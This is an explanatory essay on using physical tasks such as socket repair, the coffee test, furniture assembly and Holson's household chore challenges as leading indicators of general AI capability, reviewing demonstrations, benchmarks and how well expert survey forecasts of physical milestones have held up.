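# Physical-World Milestone Tasks as Leading Indicators of General AI Capability

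## What is a physical milestone task, and what is it meant to warn of?

A physical milestone task is a specific piece of hands-on work that forecasters name in advance, so that a machine's first success at it will count as a sign of progress in artificial intelligence. A typical candidate is replacing a faulty wall socket in a house that neither the robot nor its developers have seen. The robot has to find the fuse box, work out which switch feeds the socket, turn that switch off and check that the wires are dead. Then it unscrews the plate, moves each wire to the right terminal on the new socket, closes everything up without trapping a cable, restores the power and tests the result. Old houses add surprises, such as paint over the screws, wires cut too short, or wire colours from an outdated electrical code.

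Suppose a robot does this once, on video. The success would show that a single machine can combine seeing, deciding and careful handling in a place that nobody prepared for it. It would not show how many attempts failed first, or whether the robot could do the same job next door. It also would not show that the robot could fix a leaking tap, since its makers might have trained it on ten thousand sockets and nothing else. A failure would be hard to interpret too, because the robot's plan might be good but its gripper too thick to fit behind the plate.

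Forecasters care about the socket because they hope it indicates general capability, the ability to do most kinds of human work, including unfamiliar work, without a separate design for each kind. Many people call a system with that ability artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Its arrival would upend many jobs and institutions, so people would like some warning. But nobody can observe "most kinds of human work" directly. The essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* points out that AI researchers had never catalogued what people actually do, and that their tests cover the parts that are easy to measure. Even the essay's own first list of jobs leaves out physical work. A milestone task avoids the need for a catalogue by using one visible event as a stand-in for general capability. This works only if the event is closely tied to general capability and happens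 early enough to give useful warning.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

The term "leading indicator" comes from economics. In 1937 the United States fell back into recession, and the Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research body, which statistics would best show when the slump was ending. Moore (1983) recounts in *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators* that the economists Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns produced a list in six weeks. The list appeared in May 1938, and the recovery began in June.

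A leading indicator changes before the event of interest. The average working week in factories is one, because managers tend to add overtime before they hire. A coincident indicator, such as the number of people in work, moves with the economy. A lagging indicator, such as the interest rates on bank loans to businesses, changes afterwards.

Economists trust lists of leading indicators because they can check them against later events. Moore tested a 1950 list, built on records that ended in 1938, on the six business cycles between 1948 and 1975. At the peaks, the leading series turned early in 89% of cases, compared with 80% in the older records. The length of the warning was much less consistent, ranging from six to twenty-one months and averaging twelve, double what the older records implied.

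Recessions recur, but general capability will arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can test a candidate milestone against past arrivals. The case for any milestone has to rest on an argument about what the task demands, supported by any evidence from smaller milestones that machines have already passed. Moore's figures also suggest that a sign that reliably comes first may still leave the date very uncertain.

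Lagging indicators of AI progress are easier to name than leading ones. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay on how to design milestone tests, counts worker displacement as a lagging indicator for many jobs, because regulation and ordinary friction delay the use of machines that can already do the work. It is disputed whether a robot's first socket repair would come before or after general capability, and its value as a warning depends on which comes first.

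### Milestones, benchmark scores and economic use

A milestone is either passed or not, while a benchmark gives a score on a fixed set of tasks, so researchers can use it to compare systems and track gradual change. For example, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, reports a success rate of about 57% on RoboCasa365, a simulation benchmark where the previous best was 46.6%.

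Scores like this can fail to reflect the ability they are supposed to measure. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reviews evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Testing on real hardware is more convincing but labor-intensive, because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. It can also be gamed. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that in RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot control programs, some teams volunteered as judges but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished.

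Economic use, meaning how much paid work the machines do, is another separate measurement. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot performance on concrete tasks, describes a DYNA Robotics robot that folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. This is real commercial use, but it is little evidence that the robot can do other tasks, because towels are flat and much alike. Conversely, a robot might manage the socket repair years before anyone will insure it or pay its hourly cost.

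A system can also meet a milestone by fluke. *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of a book by a computer program called Racter, published in 1984. The book was grammatical nonsense that found a publisher because a computer had written it, but it would have met the milestone of the first book by a machine. The essay's one physical test, doing the laundry, has conditions meant to rule out such flukes. The robot must work in a real home that neither it nor its developers have seen, and it must succeed consistently across several homes. It may have as much help as a house-sitter would need, such as a short talk with the owner about where things are. The same conditions would suit the socket task.

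### Scripted, teleoperated and learned robots

Rivière and Denain define an autonomous robot as one that perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts without human control. Most industrial robots now in use do not meet this definition. Many are scripted, meaning that engineers program their movements in advance. A scripted arm on a car line can weld the same joint thousands of times because the factory delivers every joint to the same spot. Others are teleoperated, meaning that a person steers them from a distance and makes the decisions. A learned robot runs on a program trained on examples to turn camera images into movements, so it has some chance of handling an arrangement it has not encountered before.

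A robot with a learned control program can be autonomous for most of a shift and teleoperated for the rest, because autonomy depends on who controls the robot while it works, not on how its program was made. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for eight-hour shifts, but many unusual situations required a remote operator. Any human action a robot needs to continue, on site or remote, is an intervention, and a claim of autonomy means little without a count of interventions. DYNA's napkin-folding model, for example, folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no interventions.

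Video may not show whether a robot acted autonomously, because the movements of a teleoperated arm and one controlled by a learned policy can look identical. Rivière and Denain judged that one humanoid's plant-watering demonstration did not appear to be autonomous. In the socket repair, a remote operator might step in for only twenty seconds to free a screw with a damaged head, but that could easily be the hardest part of the job.

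### How a robot foundation model works

Most of the most capable robots with learned control run on a robot foundation model, which developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. The usual type is the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs motions.

Training normally begins with a vision-language model, which has learned from the internet to connect pictures with words. It can tell a socket from a light switch, but it cannot move anything. Developers then train it further on recordings that pair a robot's camera images and instructions with the movements that followed. Kadam and Parsa write the trained model as π(A | o), the probability of a run of actions A given an observation o, which consists of the images, the instruction and the robot's sense of its own position. The robot carries out a short run of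 movements, looks again and computes another. Predicting a run instead of a single movement limits the build-up of small errors.

Those recordings used to come almost entirely from teleoperation, which is slow and requires a robot for every hour of data. The company Physical Intelligence gathered about 10,000 hours for its model π0. Xiaomi's team instead recorded more than 100,000 hours of manipulation with handheld grippers and cameras, without a robot. The team used roughly 10,000 more hours, most of them from robots, to train the model to control robot arms and follow instructions as people naturally give them.

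The last step is fine-tuning, which is extra training on one task. In a simple version described by a designer of humanoid-robot challenges in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, someone teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times and the developers train a model on the resulting data. Good pretraining reduces the data needed. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* needed on average less than ten hours of data per task to reach 75% success on four difficult jobs, compared with 40% for the older model π0.5. By October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) had announced a service that lets customers upload their data, fine-tune a model and run it on their own machines.

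Judging a milestone therefore requires knowing what the robot had practised. A model fine-tuned on hundreds of socket replacements and a model never trained on the job might both succeed, but only the second success would be much evidence of ability at unfamiliar work. There is now some evidence of transfer, meaning success on objects, places or tasks absent from training. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot folding laundry although the developers had no folding data for that robot. The humanoid maker Figure sent its robots into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

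General knowledge seems to contribute less to this than one might expect. When Physical Intelligence removed parts of π0.5's training data to see their effects, it found that recordings from other robots and other places mattered for performance in unseen homes. Web data mainly helped with unfamiliar objects, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. Anthropic tested a general AI model as a supervisor for a vision-language-action model. The pair did worse than the robot model alone, although the best supervisors closed most of the gap and helped on tasks that the robot model could not do by itself.

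### Moravec's paradox and the appeal of the trades

Roboticists noticed long ago that machines can do well on intellectual tasks and poorly on physical ones. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This pattern, in which what is easy for people can be hard for machines and the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained it by evolution. He argued that sight and movement feel effortless because animals have been refining them for a very long time, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels hard because people are still bad at it. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but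 did not match people at marking out every cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes that Moravec's paradox amounts to a law. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* he argues that nobody has tested it, and that the pattern comes from which tasks researchers find worth discussing. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and machines, and predicting share prices is hard for both, so researchers discuss neither. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until a breakthrough around 2012. His objection about sampling looks right, so a forecaster cannot choose a milestone by how hard people find the task, or assume that manual work will stay hard to automate because it has been so far.

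The skilled trades attract forecasters partly because a job like the socket repair requires both knowledge of wiring rules and the manual skill to apply them. In addition, official catalogues and training standards already set out what an electrician does, so nobody has to invent a task, and assessors test trainees against a pass mark that no robot company set. A written exam alone would be a poor guide. *Toward Better AI Milestones* notes that GPT-4 passed the bar exam while lacking basic skills that practising law requires.

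A trade task also tests whether a robot can cope with the place of work. Warehouse owners can design the building around robots, which is why Rivière and Denain find picking robots in commercial use there, while most robots fail on building sites, which keep changing. An occupied house is similarly difficult for robots and slow to be adapted for them. *Toward Better AI Milestones* warns that many real-world tasks stop working as tests because, once machines can do part of a job, people reorganise the job around what is left. That should happen more slowly with forty-year-old wiring in a wall, but it could still happen if manufacturers began to sell sockets shaped for robot grippers, so a careful version of the task would specify the existing fittings.

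## Which physical tests of general intelligence have been proposed, and what became of them?

The socket repair is an invented example, but researchers, engineers and forecasters have proposed real tests of the same kind since at least 2005. Most sound precise until a robot comes close to passing, when people start to argue about what the wording allows.

### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

The best-known test is the "coffee test", which *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces to a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In July 2007, he told the magazine PC World that no robot would ever be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. According to Assembly Magazine, he later challenged inventors to build a robot that could come into his own house and brew a perfect cup.

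Making coffee in one known house is far easier for a robot than making it in any house, because its team could film the kitchen beforehand. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) sets stricter rules. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary house or flat, rings or knocks, explains itself to whoever answers, and goes in when the householder invites it. It then has to find the kitchen, the equipment and the coffee, make a cup to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots.

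Adams and colleagues thought the coffee test would be extremely hard to cheat on. They argued that a team could load in a database of every coffee maker on the market, but that programming the hand movements for each machine in each kitchen would be too expensive. The only affordable approach would be to build a robot that learns, and a robot that can learn to make coffee should be able to learn other household chores. They compared the robot with a ten-year-old, who could pass in the vast majority of houses after a week of practice in various homes.

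Passing the coffee test may not show that a robot can do other chores. Instead of programming every movement or building a general learner, developers can now fine-tune a model on many recordings of one chore. A company with recordings from enough kitchens might pass the test with a robot that cannot lay a table. The rules don't limit this kind of practice, and they don't specify how many houses the robot must manage, how many attempts it gets, how long it may take or whether instant coffee counts.

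By late 2026 several teams had shown parts of the task. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a robot that makes coffee in a busy kitchen, and TechSpot reports that Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, prepared an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. Neither account describes a robot arriving at a stranger's door, which is the central part of the test. The Orlando television station WFTV still treats entering an unfamiliar home and finishing a task there as the harder challenge for home robots. Some humanoid makers claim that their machines serve coffee to visitors, but Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, says in *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* that most humanoids on show are either remote-controlled or limited to very specific routes and chores.

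Progress has been faster on the reasoning part of the test. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a person makes coffee by following a chatbot's instructions. When one reader tried this, the chatbot repeatedly told them to press a button that was not the power button, and so concluded that the espresso machine was broken. Another reader tried it at home with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and saw no real mistakes. A test in one apartment is weak evidence, but it suggests that the main things a coffee robot now lacks are reliable manipulation and vision.

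### Every job on the list

Adams and colleagues describe the coffee test as a special case of the much larger "employment test". Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed that test in 2005 to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, Nilsson says that programs should be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and that the fraction of jobs machines can do acceptably would measure progress. He listed 22 sample job titles from an American job listing service. About eight are mainly manual, including housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, dishwasher and small-engine repairer. Others range from proofreader to marriage counsellor.

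A fraction is more useful than a single yes-or-no event because it can rise gradually and give warning. But Nilsson did not say how to count jobs. If every job title counts once, dishwashers matter as much as programmers. Weighting by wages or number of workers would give a different figure, and someone still has to decide what "acceptably" means. Jobs also disappear, and MIRI notes that Nilsson handled this by asking only whether machines could automate a job, whether or not anyone has done so. The test therefore doesn't depend on employers' decisions, but nobody can score it from employment statistics.

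MIRI suggested fixing Nilsson's test by using a fixed list of economically important jobs, with a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. It conceded that probably no single person could pass them all. A long list also encourages a shortcut that Adams and colleagues call the "big switch statement", a separate narrow program for each task with a simple selector to choose among them. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach any job, but the fraction of jobs his test measures would be the same if a collection of narrow programs did the same work.

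Machines had made little progress on the manual jobs by early 2026. Of the jobs in Nilsson's sample, they had probably come closest to hand packing. Rivière and Denain describe Amazon's Vulcan arm, which picks and stows thousands of kinds of warehouse goods at close to human speed. It works in an area closed to people and signals for help with the rare items it cannot handle. They found no robot that had attempted a complete recipe, such as pasta or salad.

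Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used two example jobs, the first of which is caring for a person growing old at home. He admits that it is unclear what qualifies as general intelligence and that he could have picked other jobs. But if home care includes lifting, cooking, cleaning and noticing when something is wrong, that job alone may be harder to pass with a collection of narrow programs than a list of 22 separate jobs.

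### Flat-pack furniture and a model Ferrari

In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled enough judges for its promoters to claim that it had passed the Turing test. In a conversation printed in Scientific American (2017), the same chatbot guessed that an ant has three legs. At a workshop in Texas in January 2015, AI researchers discussed a set of replacements for the test, including an "Ikea test" in which a robot would build furniture from the instructions in the box. According to Vice's *The Plan to Replace the Turing Test with a Turing Olympics*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who chaired the workshop, expected the contest to begin in simulation, but to win in the end, a team would need a real robot and real parts. The organisers had not yet written the rules and were still discussing whether a person could help and whether the robot had to match a child, an average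 adult or an expert.

Three years later a machine appeared to pass. Suárez-Ruiz, Zhou and Pham reported in *Can robots assemble an IKEA chair?* (2018) that two ordinary industrial arms had assembled the frame of a STEFAN chair from randomly scattered parts in a single take, inserting all 28 pins. It took 20 minutes and 19 seconds, more than half of which the system spent planning its movements. The Economist's *IKEA furniture and the limits of AI* called this "the Kamprad test", after IKEA's founder, and joked about the end of human mastery of the planet. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Continue Attempting to Master Ikea Furniture Assembly* called the robot autonomous "(ish)", with good reason, because the engineers had programmed the order of the steps. The robots never had to follow the instructions, the part that had made the task interesting as a test of intelligence.

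Rivière and Denain closed that gap in their 2026 version. The robot has to build something comparable to an IKEA dressing table, using a model it has not trained on and taking at most four times as long as the average person, and the result must be sound enough for normal use. They place this task at the "early research stage", the lowest of their five categories. In the closest demonstration they found, from the University of California, Berkeley, a robot positions one kind of plank while a person does all the screwing, and the last plank has special handles to make it easier to grip. The Berkeley robot appears to do less than the Singapore arms did in 2018, but those arms carried out a fixed plan for a known chair, and the newer standard requires the robot to work out a plan for furniture it has never handled.

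The most widely cited public forecast of general AI includes a similar requirement. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is an open question on a forecasting website. Its criteria require a single unified software system that can pass a two-hour conversation test with hostile judges, score highly on a broad set of exam questions, solve interview-level programming problems, and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or an equivalent, from instructions a person could read. One demonstration of the assembly is enough. Manifold's prediction market of the same name uses the same criteria.

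The wording is more careful than that of the coffee test, and it requires a unified system in order to rule out a bundle of specialised programs. The assembly clause is still loose. It sets no time limit, allows any suitable robot arms or hands, and does not forbid practice on the same kit. A team could in principle fine-tune a model on hundreds of teleoperated builds of that Ferrari and present a video of the one attempt that worked.

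Forecasts on the question have moved both ways. When about 1,500 people had taken part, the median date was April 2030, with a one-in-four chance of arrival by October 2026. Copies of the page saved by Longterm Wiki show an estimate of April 2033 in late February 2026 and September 2032 in mid-March. Because the question's definition of general AI includes assembling the model car, general AI cannot arrive under it before a robot can do the assembly, whatever software can do by then. The forecast therefore cannot help settle whether general AI or this physical milestone will come first.

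### Fifteen household chores

The fullest trial of physical milestones so far began in September 2025, when Benjie Holson, a roboticist who writes a newsletter, published 15 household challenges under the name "Humanoid Olympic Games" and demonstrated them himself. He had been disappointed by a robot sports competition that featured kickboxing. Videos of robots folding laundry had impressed him, but he thought they misled people. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he explains that folding suits the current method of fine-tuning a model on teleoperated demonstrations. Robots trained this way had no sense of force at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. He chose chores that he thought would require developers to overcome those limits.

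A team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. The first team to succeed won a medal, and Holson reserved the right to be arbitrary about entries that broke the spirit of the contest. The table lists the challenges and marks those that Physical Intelligence did not win, whether someone else won them or nobody did.

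| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door with a lever: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door with a lever |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Pick the right key from a ring and use it |
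| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange by hand: unclaimed |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper | Wash a greasy pan |

Holson expected a winner for the round-knob door by December. IHMC Robotics, a research group in Florida, won it on 16 October, in 18 seconds. He expected some of the other bronzes to take a month or two, silver and gold another six months, and the hardest tasks a year to eighteen months. On 22 December Physical Intelligence released videos covering most of the list, which put the contest about a year and three months ahead of his schedule. His forecast that the dress shirt was three to ten years away has held up. He thought so partly because a strong, dexterous hand would struggle to fit inside a sleeve, and Physical Intelligence did not attempt the task because its gripper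 was too wide.

Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 challenges, but ten is the fairer figure. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the company's account, covers 11, but the company does not count peeling the orange because its robot broke the rules by using a metal tool. In smaller departures, some of the robots were arms on a fixed base, although Holson had intended the challenges for mobile robots, and the key started on a table instead of dropping into the robot's hand. Holson still lists the original one-handed version of the key task as unclaimed.

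How the robots did the tasks matters more for choosing milestones than how soon they did them. Holson, an expert who had worked on robot hands, had assumed that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would need a sense of force. When he visited Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots had none. A camera on the wrist shows the rubber fingers deforming and the knife pressing into the bread, and the model judges force from these images. Holson had picked these tasks to force new techniques, but the existing technique and more demonstrations were enough. Anyone who picks a milestone because it "requires" some ability is also guessing about methods that nobody has tried yet, and may be wrong too.

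### What the videos left out

Under Holson's rules, one clean recording earns a medal. Physical Intelligence reported that its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and completed 72% of the steps. That rate is high enough for the contest, since a team would need about two tries to film a success, but too low for household tasks such as opening a front door. The company said that the robots were often inconsistent and that it had not done everything it could to raise the success rate.

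For most of the tasks, the developers had collected less than nine hours of data on that particular chore. The robots therefore needed practice on each chore, but nine hours is very little, and someone outside the company had chosen the chores. Physical Intelligence also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the same tasks, without the earlier training on robot data. That version failed every task and got only 9% of the way on average, so the general robot training accounted for much of the success. It is fair to conclude that one method could learn a wide range of new chores with little practice on each, which would have been hard to believe a few years earlier.

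Holson's list had 15 different chores, but nobody had to repeat any of them with another sock or another door. Rivière and Denain noted that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the developers had trained it on those particular locks. It worked about five times slower than a person, and no video showed it opening any other lock. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting and a different sock might be enough to make the robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

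Even so, the result led him to cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He had expected it to take much longer for a robot to do anything useful in a human space, even as a demonstration.

### The harder list

Holson then published 15 new challenges, and admits in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that the first set must have been too easy. Several of the new tasks involve fast movement, which the first list had avoided, such as catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail flush with the wood and throwing a yo-yo. Others are long or need the whole body, such as taking out the rubbish through a door and a gate, or putting a cover on a duvet within 46 minutes. In another, the robot and a person carry a coffee table through a door together. In the finger events, the robot must open a granola bar, find page 67 in a paperback and sort a hand of cards while keeping them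 hidden.

Readers of the first list had complained that the cleaning robots were waving a sponge around without getting anything clean, so Holson added a task to clean up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue on the counter. He also dropped the requirement for normal-speed video, because he could not get robot companies to stop speeding up their footage. The video still has to be free of cuts.

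Holson has named no winners in the post, but other events give some idea of where robots stand. At humanoid games in August 2026, robots broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails, which is only a silver-medal task on Holson's list, according to Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026). Sporting results are weak evidence of general competence. After a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, Brooks told Scientific American that people who see a machine do one thing well wrongly assume it has a person's general competence. Most of Holson's viewers could probably make the same mistake.

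### From desert races to paid rides

Government contests have used stricter rules. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. The course was 142 miles long, and the best of the 15 starters covered less than eight. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. DARPA gave the teams the route only two hours before the start, so they could not rehearse it. The November 2007 race took place on the streets of a closed air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic laws and drive among other moving cars. Six of the 11 finalists completed it, and Carnegie Mellon University's entry won.

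These races fixed the distance, the time and the amount of preparation, which the coffee test and Holson's first list left partly or wholly unspecified. The races had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and a few hours of driving cannot reveal a fault that occurs once in a million miles. Google began testing its cars on public roads in 2009. Its successor, Waymo, started charging passengers near Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018, with a human behind the wheel, and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. Holson points out that he could not buy a ride until 2024. The wait from Google's first road tests was nine, eleven or fifteen years, depending on which of these counts as the product. It is longer if counted from 1995, when a Carnegie Mellon van steered itself for 98% of a drive across the United States.

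Driving also needed less general intelligence than some people had expected. MIRI wrote in 2013 that an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have seen a car as capable as Google's self-driving car as a sign that general AI had arrived. Google achieved this capability partly by mapping roads in great detail beforehand. MIRI also quotes a 1958 paper on computer chess by Allen Newell and colleagues, who worried that a machine might play well through some trick that was to human thought what the wheel is to the leg.

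DARPA's next big contest, the Robotics Challenge, followed the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. In its final, in June 2015, robots had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, did all eight in under 45 minutes. It was a humanoid that could kneel and roll on wheels in its legs, which avoided much of the risk of falling. Many of its rivals fell repeatedly. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, values contests built on everyday tasks because they can expose what happens when things go wrong.

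The eight tasks were closer to a tradesperson's work than anything on Holson's lists, but people directed the robots remotely over a deliberately poor connection. The scores therefore combine the robot's ability with the operators', and nobody can separate the two. IHMC Robotics, which came second in 2015, won Holson's first door medal ten years later without an operator.

Commercial robots still rely on people in the same way. In February 2026 a company that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models reported that the newest version reduced fatigue for its remote intervention team, so the team was still at work. If household robots took as long as Waymo did to get from road tests to paying customers, robots that do the chores filmed in December 2025 would go on sale between 2034 and 2040. Holson's "at least six years" allows for something a little faster. That is possible because a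 slow robot on wheels can do less damage than a car at speed, but a home robot would also have to do dozens of jobs instead of one.

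## How accurate have forecasts of physical milestones been?

Holson's forecast for his household chores was more than a year too slow, but it was only one roboticist's forecast for one list of tasks. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues collected many more forecasts in three surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would manage dozens of specific tasks. Only a few of the tasks are physical, but enough time has passed to check some of the answers.

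### Who answered, and what they were asked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports survey answers from 352 researchers, 21% of the 1,634 contacted, who had all published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers the next two rounds of the survey. In 2022, 738 people from the same two conferences replied, a 17% response rate. In 2023 the team added four publication venues, offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate. None of the six venues specialises in robotics, so the respondents are mostly people who build software.

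The researchers had to say when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Half named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of success within fixed periods, such as ten or twenty years. The two forms should give the same answer, but they don't. In 2023 the 50% date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 17 years away in the first form and 34 in the second.

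Each person saw only a few tasks, so the sample for each task was small. In 2016, the question about folding laundry got 30 answers, the one about running 28 and the one about Lego 35.

The table gives the median year for each physical item, the year by which the typical respondent gave success a 50% chance. The 2016 and 2022 figures for laundry, running and Lego come from the blogger Scott Alexander's compilation in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Grace and colleagues chart the 2023 medians without listing the years, so the 2023 column gives ranges.

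| Item | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2021.5 | 2027 | by 2033 | Probably not met; disputable |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 2032 | by 2033 | Met in substance, April 2026 |
| Build any Lego set from the pieces and instructions, with non-specialised robot hardware | 2026 | 2027 | by 2033 | Probably not met |
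| Drive trucks better and more cheaply than human drivers | 2027 | later than in 2016 | after 2033 | Not met for the whole job |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | not asked | not asked | between 2033 and 2047 | Not met |

The 2016 dates depend somewhat on the method. When Grace's team combined both forms of the question, the medians were about 2022 for laundry, early 2028 for running and late 2024 for Lego.

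### Has a machine done any of them?

Running is the clearest case. In 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half marathon in Beijing and only six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). A year later, a robot made by the Chinese company Honor won the race in 50:26 while navigating by itself. The human record was 57:20 (Xinhua, 2026, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*). The robot averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 km, and nobody has run 5,000 metres on a track in under twelve and a half. On a strict reading this may not count, because the survey specified a 5 km race against the fastest runners and this was a longer race against the clock. But the same robot would very likely win the shorter race.

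The jump from six finishers to a world-beating time took one year, so anyone who watched the 2025 race and still trusted the 2022 median forecast of 2032 would have had very little warning. Sprinting also improved quickly. At the Beijing robot games in August 2026, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, and ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reported a time of 8.86 seconds three days later. According to Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, roboticists regard sprinting as the easy part of the problem.

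Laundry is harder to judge because the survey's wording covers quality, speed and, through the word "feasible", what a lab could do if it tried. Robots already fold laundry, some for paying customers. But DYNA's napkin-folding robot averaged only about one napkin every 100 seconds, and shirts are harder than napkins. A forecaster could still argue that the milestone is met because Google or Physical Intelligence would reach the speed of shop staff within a year if either tried. Nobody can refute that without running the project. The feasibility clause was probably meant to separate ability from commercial interest, but it leaves the result to the judge's opinion.

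The Lego item requires the ability to build any model, so a robot that built one model after hundreds of practice runs would not meet it, although it might meet the Metaculus requirement for a model Ferrari. Rivière and Denain put the closest comparable task, assembling unfamiliar flat-pack furniture, at the early research stage in 2026. The 2016 median forecast for Lego runs out at the end of this year.

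The truck driving question was about an occupation and set a higher bar, requiring unaided machines to do the job better and more cheaply than people. In 2025 Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody driving. Motorway runs between depots are only part of a trucker's work, which also includes city streets, loading yards, bad weather and paperwork. It is also hard to judge whether a machine is "unaided". Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, lists three groups of people who help Waymo's apparently self-driving cars: customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers left open. If trucks depend on similar help, a strict reader would not count them, even if they were cheaper than human drivers.

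House wiring, which Grace's team added in 2023, is the survey item closest to the socket repair. The machine gets a one-sentence description and the information a human electrician would get, but no other help. Wiring a new house is in some ways easier than working in an occupied one, since there are no old cables or painted-over screws, but it takes far longer than repairing a socket.

### Scoring the forecasts

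The Brier score is the usual way to score probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Levermore (2023), *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, used this method to score the forecasts for the 32 tasks in the first survey. Levermore judged that machines had managed ten of the tasks by February 2023, compared with about nine that the experts had expected. AI Impacts has published two copies of the post with the same date but different scores. The blog copy gives 0.19, and the main-site copy, Levermore (2023), gives 0.21. Neither is marked as a correction, but applying the stated method to the post's own table of forecasts gives 0.21, so that is the safer figure.

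Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well, partly because randomly shuffling their dates among the tasks produced a worse score, 0.31. That was a single shuffle, though, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22. The experts had a good idea of how many tasks would be achieved but very little idea of which ones. Levermore's method rounds their probabilities down, which worsens their score, so they may have known slightly more than this suggests.

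Six software tasks, including writing simple Python code and answering open-ended factual questions, account for about 70% of the total penalty, because the experts had given each a 10% chance and machines had already done all six. Laundry, running and Lego together account for 4%. The experts scored much better on these physical tasks because they had given two of the three low odds of being done by then, and no robot had done any of them.

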